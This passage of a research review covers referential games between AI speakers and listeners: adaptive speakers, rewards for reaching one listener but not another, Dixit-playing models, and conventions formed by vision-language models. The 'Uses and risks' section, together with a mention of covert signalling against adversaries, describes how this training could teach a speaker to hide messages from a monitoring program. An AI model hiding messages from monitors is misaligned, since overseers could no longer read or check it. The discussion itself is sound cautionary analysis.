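where *H* is the uncertainty about which group a listener belongs to and *I* is how much one grouping reveals about the other. For 25 clusters of equal size, it is 0 if the two groupings match perfectly and about 9.3 bits if they are unrelated. The groups were much closer to the real clusters than random groups were, though they didn't match them exactly.

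The researchers conclude that the speaker forms a general picture of each kind of listener. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because a simple list of which attributes had worked would also look similar for listeners with similar gaps. A more direct test would check whether a failure with "brown back" lowers the speaker's estimate of how well "orange legs" will work before the speaker has tried it.

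### A colour-blind listener over 100 games

For a smaller demonstration, Corona and colleagues used the bird photographs and five clusters of listeners. Each cluster had trouble with one type of attribute: colour, shape, size, pattern or length. If the clusters were equally common, a speaker had a 20% chance of meeting a colour-blind listener, as in the example with the cups.

In the first game, the speaker described birds by their most distinctive colours, such as a brown back or a rufous (reddish-brown) belly, and the colour-blind listener chose wrongly. By game 10, the speaker mentioned colours less often. For one pair of birds, it mentioned a spotted belly, although orange legs would have been a clearer difference to a listener with normal vision. By game 100, it almost always used attributes other than colour, such as a duck-like shape or a stripe above the eye.

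The researchers chose examples in which the speaker lost the first game, so these sessions don't show how often it started badly. The speaker changed its words gradually in them, whereas in the calculation with the cups it switches after one failure. Slower switching makes sense here because a colour-blind listener that guesses between two photographs is right half the time, so a loss is weaker evidence of colour-blindness than it is with three cups. The speaker also has to consider four other kinds of listener and learn from experience what is given in the calculation.

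### When the vision networks differ

In these experiments, the speaker and the listeners scored photographs with the same vision network. When Corona and colleagues then gave the speaker one network and all the listeners another, performance dropped sharply. The speaker still did better than one that named attributes at random, and on the animal photographs it still improved as it played more games.

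The guessing rule may explain why this is so much harder. Suppose the speaker's network gives the target 0.9 for "spotted" and the distractor 0.5, while the listener's network gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A listener that understands "spotted" perfectly will pick the wrong photograph every time. The memory records a failure for "spotted", even though the listener understands the word and may agree with the speaker about the next pair. A record of which attributes failed is therefore a poor guide when the two networks disagree about particular photographs.

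Mahaut and colleagues' agents had no such trouble with different networks on familiar kinds of photograph. Training could adjust their code to suit both networks, whereas Corona and colleagues' speaker has to use a fixed list of attributes. Corona and colleagues' result is a concern for systems that explain things to people, the application they had in mind, because a speaker may learn to work around concepts a listener lacks and still be unprepared for a listener that sees differently.

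### Learned codes and longer messages

Corona and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made code, but in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020), the speaker and listener learn their code while the speaker keeps track of the listener's beliefs. Both agents see all the candidates. After each message, the listener either picks a candidate or waits for another message, and every message carries a penalty.

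The speaker keeps an estimate of the probability the listener assigns to each candidate being the target. Before it speaks, it predicts how each possible message would change those probabilities. During training, it sees the listener's actual probabilities after each message and corrects its estimates. In the tests, it has to rely on its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues train the speaker and listener in alternation, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Each agent can therefore adapt to the other's latest habits without those habits changing in the meantime. The agents learned to draw inferences like those of the more sophisticated listener in the rational speech acts model. They also identified targets more accurately than agents trained by earlier methods.

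This speaker tracks which object its only listener currently has in mind, whereas Corona and colleagues' speaker tracks which concepts a listener understands and has to start learning again with each new listener.

Later speakers have used whole sentences instead of single attributes. Of these, Zhu and colleagues' speaker most closely resembles Corona and colleagues' speaker, but it didn't probe its listener. It had 20 games to learn which languages the listener knew. In training, it chose half of its messages at random from its list of candidate descriptions. In the tests, it always sent the description that its model of the listener rated best. Deliberate probing early in the session might have brought its results closer to those of a speaker with a perfect model of the listener.

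In *She adapts to her student* (Greco, Bagade and colleagues, 2023), an expert speaker also adapts its sentences to a less knowledgeable listener over repeated games. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* does not have its speaker learn about the listener during the game, and leaves this to future work.

### More realistic listeners

Corona and colleagues' colour-blind listener is bad at colours in general, whereas real colour-blindness is more selective. In the Farnsworth D-15 test, a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue, and the mistakes show whether the person is red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind. A speaker that learned to avoid all colours with such a person would leave out many colour words that are still useful.

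Asking a vision-language model to play a colour-blind listener may not solve this. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) told models which type of colour-blindness to imitate and then gave them the cap test, but they reproduced only part of the textbook pattern. A reviewer of Corona and colleagues' paper suggested using human listeners instead.

Another option is to measure how an existing model responds to certain words. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that had to change a colour when given instructions such as "make it somewhat more red". The listener has no candidates to choose from, so the task is closer to a reconstruction game. The speaker knows the target colour and has to choose among "a little", "somewhat" and "much".

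The researchers first tried each phrase on a set of practice colours and recorded how far the listener typically moved. These were the median steps towards red for the language model Qwen3-14B, on a standard scale of colour differences:

| Phrase | Typical step |
|---|---|
| "A little" | 1.1 |
| "Somewhat" | 6.8 |
| "Much" | 76.3 |

The model ranks the three phrases in the right order, but its steps are very uneven in size. Suppose the colour needs to move 24 units towards red. A fixed rule of using "much" for any distance over 18 units would typically send it 52 units past the target, further away than it started. A speaker that accounts for the typical step sizes would say "somewhat", which leaves the colour about 17 units short.

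Loyola and colleagues tested this method on 128 new colours. After one correction, the average distance from the target was 6.9 with this method and 12.4 with the fixed rule for Qwen3-14B, and 5.9 compared with 11.1 for Gemma 4 12B. Most of the benefit came from large corrections, where the fixed rule could overshoot badly. The method didn't consistently bring more colours within 5 units of the target, because three phrases don't allow much precision.

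Corona and colleagues' listeners either understand a word or don't. In this experiment, Qwen3-14B usually moves the colour in the right direction, so a speaker that recorded only whether Qwen3-14B understood "more red" would miss the problem.

### Listeners that learn too

The listeners in Corona and colleagues' game never change, so only the speaker can adapt. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), both agents can see the target, message and guess from every earlier round, so the listener can also learn how its partner uses words. People also adapt to each other. When they describe the same abstract shapes repeatedly, they use fewer words each time, and *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) found that how much they shorten a description depends on whether the listener got that shape wrong the time before.

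People don't always keep track of each partner separately. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites evidence that when adapting to individuals brings no advantage, speakers settle on words that suit their partners in general. The memory of Corona and colleagues' speaker is useful because its listeners have different gaps in what they understand.

Agents with access to a shared history may not use it. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, pairs of GPT-5 agents could draw on all their earlier rounds and found the right shape 95% of the time. To test whether the agents were adapting to each other, the researchers compared descriptions of the same shape by agents from different pairs. Their wording overlapped as much as that of real partners. Human partners' wording was more alike than that of people from different pairs, and the difference grew as they played.

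## Rewarding a speaker for reaching one listener and not another

The speakers described so far all tried to help their listeners find the target. In the board game Dixit, the speaker also needs at least one listener to miss it. Each player holds cards with surreal, storybook-like pictures. The speaker secretly picks one of their cards and gives a clue to it, and every other player adds a card from their own hand that might fit the clue. These players then vote on which card is the speaker's. The speaker gets 3 points if some but not all of them find the card, and nothing otherwise (Kunda and Rabkina, *Creative Captioning*, 2020).

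A good clue often relies on knowledge that only some players have. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player whose clue for a card showing a woman in a long blue cloak was "Let it go", after a song in the film *Frozen*. Three of the four other players found the card.

Singh, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Know your audience*, turned this idea into a referential game with two listeners. The speaker has to reach one of them, the intended listener, without reaching the other, the excluded listener. Its reward is

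$$R=a_{\text{intended}}-a_{\text{excluded}}$$

where *a* is 1 if that listener picks the target and 0 if not. The speaker gets 1 if only the intended listener finds the target, −1 if only the excluded listener does, and 0 if both or neither do.

This differs from Dixit, where a speaker can score with a vague clue. If two listeners each have an independent, even chance of finding the card, exactly one of them finds it half of the time, and the speaker scores whichever one it is. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, which they call listener subtraction, the same clue earns nothing on average, because rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely. The speaker gains in the long run only if the intended listener understands something better than the excluded one does.

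### The speaker and its listeners

The speaker sees only the target. A frozen visual encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small network, the adapter, converts these into a form that a frozen language model can read as the start of a text. The language model then continues the text with a caption.

Singh and colleagues trained only the adapter, which has about 1.6 million of the speaker's 1.7 billion parameters. They froze the rest to limit language drift, and found more drift when they trained more of the speaker. The adapter was first trained to produce ordinary captions from a large collection of captioned images. In the game, it was trained with REINFORCE, with a small penalty for each word, and the speaker received no information about how the listeners differed or what to say.

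Both listeners were frozen copies of ALIGN, a pretrained network that scores how well a text matches an image. Each listener chose the best match among the target and three random distractors. They differed only in the pictures they received. The intended listener saw the originals, while the excluded listener saw versions cropped to the top-right quarter, heavily blurred or converted to greyscale.

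### What the speaker learned to say

Most of the experiments used small pictures of clothing, each in one of eight random colours. In the cropping experiment, every picture had one item in the top right and another in the bottom left, so the excluded listener saw only one of them.

The speaker learned a different way of talking for each pair of listeners. With the cropped pictures, "a set of shoes and a t-shirt" became "a t-shirt". With the blurred pictures, "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "a hooded jacket", because blurring hides an item's shape but not its colour. With the greyscale pictures, the same description became "yellow". These are the shares of captions that contained each kind of word:

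| Excluded listener's pictures | Word in the caption | Before the game | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | Correct item, bottom left | 29.0% | 60.2% |
| Cropped | Correct item, top right | 31.2% | 13.5% |
| Blurred | Correct item | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Blurred | Any colour | 55.6% | 0.4% |
| Greyscale | Correct item | 44.2% | 0% |
| Greyscale | Any colour | 55.6% | 100% |

With cropping and blurring, the intended listener's accuracy hardly changed during training, while the excluded listener's fell to the 25% expected from guessing, so the speaker earned its reward by withholding information from the excluded listener rather than by giving more to the intended one.

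With the greyscale listener, by contrast, the speaker quickly switched to colour words, but many of them were wrong, so both listeners did worse. Over about the next 20,000 updates, the speaker learned to name the right colours, and the intended listener's accuracy slowly recovered. By the end, it was 0.422 higher than the excluded listener's, compared with 0.089 higher before the game.

### How high the reward could go

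To judge the 0.422, it helps to know how well a perfect speaker could do. The following is a calculation, not a result from the experiment. Suppose that the eight colours are equally common and the speaker always names the right one. By the earlier formula for vague messages, with *p* = 1/8 and four candidates, the intended listener's accuracy is

$$\frac{1-(7/8)^4}{4\times 1/8}\approx0.83$$

It falls short of 1 because a distractor sometimes has the same colour as the target. If the excluded listener guesses, its accuracy is 0.25, and the average reward is about 0.58. The trained speaker got 73% of the way to that reward.

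The same formula shows why the speaker stopped naming the clothes. Suppose that there are ten equally common kinds of item and both listeners recognise them perfectly:

| Message | Intended listener | Excluded listener | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Item | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Colour and item | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

"Yellow jacket" is the best description for the intended listener, but it earns the speaker only about a fifth as much as "yellow".

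The ceiling of 0.58 isn't strict, because the excluded listener can do worse than chance, as it did in the experiment. The speaker sometimes added the word "background" to a colour, and Singh and colleagues suspect that this misled the greyscale listener. A picture of a high-heeled shoe has more black background than one of a jacket, so the word could lead the listener to choose the wrong picture. The speaker couldn't see the distractors, so it can't have been steering the listener towards a particular one. But the reward doesn't distinguish between leaving a listener uninformed and misleading it. If the speaker could mislead the greyscale listener in every round, colour words would earn it up to 0.83.

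### From clothing to photographs

The researchers also trained a speaker on photographs of everyday scenes, with greyscale versions for the excluded listener. Before the game, 2.7% of its captions contained a colour word. The speaker tried various approaches for almost 20,000 updates, then abruptly switched to naming colours. By the end, 98.8% of its captions contained a colour word. For example, "person, a cyclist, is pictured in his new bike" became "a red and white".

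The difference in accuracy rose from 0.003 to 0.156, but both listeners did far worse than at the start. Many photographs contain red and white, so the intended listener often couldn't tell which photograph the speaker meant. Colour words can also help the excluded listener, because they hint at what a photograph shows. A greyscale listener that hears "green" might look for a field. The speaker increased the difference by making its messages much less useful to the intended listener and even less useful to the excluded one.

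Some of what the speaker learned on clothing carried over to photographs without further training. The speaker used more colour words than the original captioner and separated the listeners about as well as the best prompt the researchers found. But it said "red" in nearly twice as many captions as the speaker trained on photographs, sometimes when the picture wasn't red at all.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the eight colours caused the problem. On a scale from 0 to 255, the colours average 144 for red, 112 for green and 128 for blue. When the researchers used 360 evenly spaced hues instead, the speaker did better than the best prompt, although it still used "red" a little too often. The explanation is plausible, but the new hues were more varied as well as better balanced, which may also have helped.

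### Could a prompt do the same?

Prompting the original captioner to name colours was less effective than training a speaker, though simpler. The researchers gave the captioner ten different openings to complete, such as "the color of this image is", each with and without a space at the end. The largest differences in accuracy were 0.174 on clothing and 0.019 on photographs, compared with 0.422 and 0.156 for the trained speakers. The results also depended on trivial details. When the opening was "the color of this image is", the share of clothing captions containing a colour word was either 36% or 90%, depending only on whether there was a space at the end.

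This is a weak test of prompting by today's standards, because the captioner could only continue a text, whereas current models can follow an instruction to name only colours. Training still has an advantage when nobody knows how the listeners differ, since the prompt writer has to know what to ask for.

### Why two listeners and distractors matter

To check that the excluded listener was necessary, Singh and colleagues trained speakers with only the intended listener, rewarding them whenever it found the target. These speakers became more informative in general, since they had no reason to leave out anything that would help the listener. When pictures contained two items, they correctly named the bottom-left item in 47.5% of captions and the top-right item in 47.3%. With single items, they used colour words in 95.3% of captions and also named the correct item more often than before. On photographs,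 only 10.2% of captions mentioned a colour.

In another test, the researchers kept both listeners but removed the distractors. The speaker's reward was now the difference between the two listeners' scores for how well the caption matched the target. With the greyscale listener, the speaker again used colour words almost always, but it tended to name the same colour for every picture. Presumably "yellow" fits a coloured picture better than a grey one even when the colour is wrong. This doesn't work with distractors, because a word that the speaker uses for every picture doesn't help a listener find the target.

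Distractors didn't always improve the captions. With the blurred listener, speakers named the correct item in 71.0% of captions when trained without distractors and 41.8% when trained with them.

The researchers report little language drift, but some captions were ungrammatical or repetitive. They had another language model estimate how probable the captions were as English, but this was a poor safeguard because in one run the model gave long, repetitive captions high probabilities. They didn't test the captions with people or with listeners built on a different network. Wang and colleagues' speaker had gone badly wrong with a frozen listener, though a speaker that says "yellow" is clearly in less danger than one that produces nonsense.

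### Between cooperation and conflict

In Lewis's signalling game, the speaker and listener want exactly the same thing. Economists have studied speakers and listeners whose interests differ using cheap talk, which means messages that don't in themselves affect the speaker's payoff, commit nobody to anything, and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker and listener can still communicate, but only roughly.

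In a standard example of their model, the speaker knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message and chooses a number *a*. The listener wants *a* to equal *t*, and the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between *a* and the value it wants, so *b* measures the conflict between them.

Suppose *b* is 0.05. The speaker can't simply report *t*. If the listener believed the report, the speaker would add 0.05 to it, and a listener that expected this would subtract 0.05 again. But the two can settle on three broad messages:

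| Message | Values of *t* | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If *t* is 0.2, the speaker does best if the listener chooses 0.25. The closest it can get is 0.30, by honestly saying "middle". Exaggerating to "high" would make the listener choose a number far above 0.25. The speaker is honest because the messages are too coarse for a small exaggeration.

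In this example, an equilibrium with *N* different messages exists only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b<1$$

The speaker can use up to seven messages when *b* is 0.01, but only one when *b* is 0.25 or more, so the listener then learns nothing. As in Lewis's game, there is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, if the players settle on the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better the more similar the players' preferences are.

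Learning agents seem to behave similarly. Earlier experiments with standard reinforcement learning had found no communication between competing agents. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested agents whose interests conflicted partly, to varying degrees, and found that they can learn to communicate in proportion to how much their interests agree. It also distinguishes communication from manipulation. A message can strongly influence a listener and still leave it worse off, so influence alone doesn't show that the agents are cooperating.

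Listener subtraction combines both extremes, because the speaker gains whenever the intended listener succeeds and loses whenever the excluded listener does. Both listeners receive the same message. Neither can learn, so the excluded one can't start discounting the messages, as a listener in Crawford and Sobel's model would. A greyscale listener that could learn would ignore any message that made it do worse than guessing, so the trick with "background" would stop working. It might also learn that yellow clothes look lighter than blue ones in greyscale, which would bring the speaker's reward below 0.58.

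Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, studied agents that invent a code and must keep information from an adversary. The speaker and listener succeeded when they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Their codes had fewer messages, each with more meanings. Singh and colleagues' speaker instead used ordinary English words and relied on the excluded listener being unable to see what the words referred to.

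### Language models that play Dixit

Large language models can play games like Dixit without special training, but they are not very good at giving clues that only some players understand. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) had models from 2025 play in groups of four. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the clue, all three other players found its card 59% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.

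The researchers then gave two of the players a set of stories that the other two didn't know, and told them who shared the stories. With this change, stronger models gave 30% to 50% fewer clues that everyone understood. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro hinted at a card with a turkey by mentioning a Thanksgiving dinner from a story, and only its partner found the card. In many other rounds, the clue mentioned a story but still gave the card away to everyone.

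The models seldom inferred that another player knew the same stories. GPT-5 referred to the stories in 93% of its clues when told that another player knew them, but in only 20% when not told. Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to them in 83% of its clues even when not told, but its written reasoning rarely showed awareness that another player knew them.

Kommers and colleagues compared clues from human players with clues from two smaller open models, on a scale of 1 (too vague) to 3 (too specific), with 2 as balanced. People's clues averaged 1.93, Gemma 3's 2.01 and Qwen 3.5's 2.75. Gemma 3 was about as ambiguous as people, but both models rarely referred to songs, films or stories. Balepur, Nguyen and Ki also noticed in *Can They Dixit?* (2025) that people's clues drew on outside knowledge, while models tended to describe the picture. A vague description can score in Dixit, but it wouldn't work in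 Singh and colleagues' game, where the speaker has to control which listener understands.

### Uses and risks

Singh and colleagues hope their method will help AI systems personalise their language, for example by adapting feedback to what a particular student knows. Subtraction may not be the right tool for this, because a teacher wants the student to understand and doesn't need anyone else to be confused. The method also has little to offer a listener that merely knows less. If the greyscale listener were the intended one, the speaker would have to find something that this listener could see and the colour-sighted one couldn't, and there is hardly anything like that. Rewarding only the greyscale listener's success would make more sense.

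Their other proposal seems to suit the method better. If two listeners had learned from different data, a speaker could search for words that only one of them connects with certain pictures. This might reveal a model's biases without anyone having to list suspect words in advance. The researchers haven't tried it yet. The "background" trick suggests that a speaker could find differences nobody expected, though some might only be oddities of a particular set of pictures.

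Two listeners that differ in the intended way will often differ in other ways too, so a speaker rewarded for reaching only one of them may pick up that listener's biases along with the knowledge it is supposed to use. The researchers suggest adding a listener with the unwanted bias and penalising the speaker when that listener succeeds, but this works only for biases that someone has already identified. The speaker may also inherit offensive language from its frozen language model.

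Ahuja and colleagues warn that models able to say things only some listeners understand could use this ability to deceive people, hide messages or get past safety filters. They favour testing models for the ability but strongly advise against training them to have it. Listener subtraction comes close to such training, although Andrew Lampinen is an author of both the paper on it and the later warning. If the excluded listener were a program that monitors the speaker, the same reward would train the speaker to send messages the program can't understand.

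## Pretrained vision-language models as speakers and listeners

Two vision-language models don't need to develop a code, because both can already use English. But the speaker may improve on plain English by leaving out details that its listener doesn't need, or by coining a word for something that has no short English name.

### One image in ten

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Boaz Carmeli and colleagues tested four models on flags, everyday photographs, and computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and other solids. The speaker and the listener both saw ten candidates, in different orders. The speaker described the target in English, with a limit on the number of words. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, and guessing would give 10%:

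| Images | Word limit | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | Llama 4 Maverick | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1 | 78% | 70% | 67% | 9% |
| Flags | 5 | 94% | 73% | 84% | 11% |
| Flags | 100 | 97% | 72% | 87% | 4% |
| Photographs | 1 | 91% | 82% | 79% | 14% |
| Photographs | 5 | 92% | 88% | 83% | 12% |
| Photographs | 100 | 100% | 83% | 85% | 17% |
| Solids | 1 | 50% | 51% | 54% | 11% |
| Solids | 5 | 88% | 62% | 74% | 11% |
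| Solids | 100 | 95% | 63% | 84% | 14% |

With photographs, a single word was often enough, probably because ten everyday scenes rarely share a main subject. The solids were harder, since the same few shapes and colours appear in every scene. Pixtral scored close to chance throughout. Part of its problem seems to be speaking, because it identified artificial flags 40% of the time when GPT-4o provided five-word descriptions. Fifteen people scored 85% with such descriptions, and GPT-4o scored 97%.

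When descriptions were limited to one word, some models made up words. Invented words accounted for 46% of GPT-4o's descriptions for flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for solids. Pixtral invented words more than half the time on all three sets, and Qwen2-VL never did. GPT-4o almost stopped inventing words when the limit rose to two words. Some of its inventions, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", are two English words without a space, which gets around the limit. Others, such as "blorple" for a flag, have no obvious meaning.

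Carmeli and colleagues take this as evidence that models can spontaneously invent words when space is limited. But there is little evidence that the invented words helped. On the solids, GPT-4o invented words most of the time and scored 50%, while Qwen2-VL used only existing words and scored 51%.

### A compact code and its dictionary

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to invent a compact language for the ten candidates before describing the target. The speaker wrote a dictionary, usually with about one entry per image, and the listener received a copy. One entry defined "Trianglora" as a triangular shape with a sunburst at the top. With descriptions about ten characters long, accuracy on flags was 89% in the invented language and 79% in English. Accuracy was also higher in the invented language on photographs.

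When nobody told the listener about the new language, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on flags, enough to cancel the gain there, and by 30 to 40 points on solids.

The comparison also leaves out the length of the dictionary. Each round has a new set of images, so the speaker has to send about ten definitions to shorten one message by a few characters. Once the listener has the dictionary, a single digit would be enough to pick out any of ten entries. A code like this would shorten the total text sent only if the same images came up many times.

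Two agents can sometimes communicate without sharing a dictionary if they run on the same model. In one set of tests, the listener had to make up its own dictionary from the same images. With GPT-4o as the speaker, a GPT-4o listener picked the right flag 71% of the time, compared with 43% for Qwen2-VL and 22% for Pixtral. GPT-4o's greater ability can't fully explain this, because when Pixtral described photographs, a Pixtral listener was right 71% of the time and a GPT-4o listener only 14%.

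Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so they are likely to make the same arbitrary choices, unlike agents that learn their codes separately. A dictionary is more necessary when the speaker and listener are different models. When GPT-4o shared its dictionary, the three listeners scored 98%, 94% and 88% on flags. Carmeli and colleagues also found that people and models outside a pair can fail to understand messages in an invented language.

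These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. Newer tests of GPT-5 and its successors have mostly measured whether models adapt to a partner over repeated rounds, as people do.

### How people shorten their descriptions

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives an example of how people shorten their descriptions. A patient who needs something for back pain first describes both its purpose and the small blue bottle it comes in to a nurse, but a week later just asks for the "back meds".

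Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how pairs of people agree on descriptions of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One person described 12 figures so that a partner could put them in the right order. They did this six times, with the figures in different orders, and could talk as much as they needed. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, the speaker proposes a description, and the listener can accept it by letting the conversation move on. Otherwise, they expand, repair or replace it until they both accept the result. They try to minimise their joint effort, and once they have agreed on a description, a short reminder is enough.

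The speaker in *From partners to populations* (2021) weighs information against effort, as in the rational speech acts model. Suppose a speaker scores each message by the logarithm of its chance of success, minus 0.05 per word:

| Message | Chance of success at first | Score | Chance after several successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ice skater" | 50% | −0.79 | 90% | −0.21 |
| "Ice skater, one leg raised, arms out" | 90% | −0.46 | 95% | −0.40 |

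At first, the long description is worth the effort. After it has worked a few times, the listener knows which figure the ice skater is, and the short description scores better. Without a penalty for length, the long description would always score better, because it is always at least slightly more likely to succeed. Producing words doesn't tire a language model, so it may have no reason to shorten its messages.

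### Whether models do the same

Hua and Artzi tested five models as speakers in games with four similar photographs, each the target six times. GPT-4 was the listener. When given only the rules of the game, none of the speakers became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude used longer messages as the game went on, while the two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, tended to repeat their first description of each photograph.

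The researchers then made the instructions more and more explicit. When told to give no more information than necessary, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages. When told directly to use shorter and shorter messages, Gemini did so too. But all three kept introducing new words, so the listener had to work out each time whether the speaker still meant the same photograph. They settled on short, stable names only when also told to reuse words from their earlier messages.

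Models were better at understanding short names than at producing them. Hua and Artzi gave GPT-4 the messages from recorded games between people. With the full history of each game, GPT-4 picked the right photograph 88.9% of the time in the first repetition and 91.2% in the last. Without the history, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8%, because the later messages depended more on what the partners had said before. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) reports a similar decline when tangram descriptions were shown out of their original order, although people and some models did best with descriptions from the second repetition.

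In an easier version, the photographs appeared only once and kept the same labels throughout. GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% by the end. They may have done this partly by remembering which words went with which label, without using the photographs.

*TRACE* summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell that tested five newer models on tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of models didn't form comparable conventions.

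GPT-5 kept its descriptions long as well. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, people's descriptions shrank to about 30% of their original number of content words, while GPT-5 pairs' descriptions stayed at about 90%. People used names such as "the batman", while an agent might describe a shape as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The agents had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions because they mentioned each shape 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people had already shortened theirs by the second mention.

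### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two experiments from early 2026 compared human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5, partners took turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds and found out after each round whether they had succeeded. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2, 89 pairs put 12 pictures of baskets in order four times. The same partner always described the pictures, and the two could converse freely.

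| Pair | Tangrams, first and last block of ten rounds | Baskets, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 80% to over 90% |
| Two copies of the model | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

The tangram pairs clearly used their history, since they started far below the human pairs and ended above them. But their messages barely got shorter, going from 58 words to 56, while people's went from 20 to 6. A listener that remembers everything can match a long description to the same description from an earlier round, so the speaker can succeed by repeating itself.

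The models' accuracy with the baskets fell over the rounds. The speaker sometimes described the wrong basket or described the baskets in the wrong order, and it added new details to descriptions that had already worked.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared the prompts directly on the basket task. One prompt asked the models to be informative but concise. The other told them to shorten their descriptions from round to round, as Jones and colleagues had done in a second experiment. The study tested GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5, with ten sessions for each combination of model and prompt.

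With the general request, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these counts fell only modestly over time. The explicit instruction to shorten cut the averages by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 then settled on names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and its accuracy remained high at 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 92.5% in the last round. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as answer format, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

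Accuracy was high with both prompts, unlike in the original basket experiment. In the follow-up, the models had both the earlier dialogue and the earlier pictures, while in the original they had only the earlier dialogue. The original decline may therefore have been partly a memory problem caused by the set-up.

### People paired with models

The mixed pairs did worst in both experiments. With the tangrams, their accuracy started at 54% and reached only about 70%. With the baskets, pairs in which the model described and a person listened started at 85%, but their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Pairs in which a person described and the model listened had the lowest first-round accuracy of any group, did not improve, and needed the most words.

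Jones and colleagues noticed that people described tangrams with analogies, such as "the ice skater", far more often than GPT-5 did. Analogies made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in model pairs, where most of the rest mentioned geometric shapes. They therefore told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and about half were analogies. Mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than before, but still clearly less accurate than human pairs, so brevity and style explain little of the gap. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models see or understand the figures differently, which would be a listener asymmetry.

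Pairs of different models may have the same difficulty. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5. The pairs with Gemini fell to 50% by the fourth round, and the pairs with Claude never exceeded 62.5%. They ran each combination at most twice, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is consistent with the same-model advantage that Carmeli and colleagues found.

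### Training models to be brief

Training, like instructions, can also make messages shorter. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker based on Gemma 3 to balance success against length. They simulated games with four images, using a second model as the listener. In each round, the speaker produced four possible descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed the target from each. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over any that was longer or had failed.

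The training never compares a message with those from earlier rounds. Messages get shorter anyway, because after a few rounds the listener can understand descriptions that would have failed at the start.

The researchers then tested the speaker with people. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By an image's fourth repetition, people responded 52% faster to descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to descriptions of tangrams. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. With a speaker trained only for brevity, a GPT-5-mini listener performed close to chance.

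Some human speakers don't adapt either. Vaduguru and colleagues found that some people kept giving long descriptions with new words, and that their listeners took longer to respond.

### Learning a new language together

People and models can also learn to communicate in a language that neither knew beforehand. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 human pairs, 15 model pairs and 15 mixed pairs. The partners learned nonsense words such as "watopo" for 15 combinations of shape, colour and number. They then used the language to pick a target out of four candidates and could change its words as they went along. The model was Llama 3 70B, which can't process images, so it received lists of attributes where people saw pictures.

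Human pairs improved from 52% in the first round of the game to 80% in the fourth. Model pairs communicated well from the first round but didn't improve. Mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time. They finished behind the other two groups but far above the 25% expected from guessing, and were still improving when the game ended. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the tangram and basket experiments, because the model had no pictures to misinterpret.

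The researchers also asked for names for all 27 possible combinations. Of the names from human pairs, 84% were unique, compared with 62% for model pairs. The models often used one word for several things, which lowers accuracy only slightly in this game. Suppose 17 words cover the 27 combinations, with ten of the words standing for two each. Against three random distractors, a listener that knew the words would still be right about 96% of the time.

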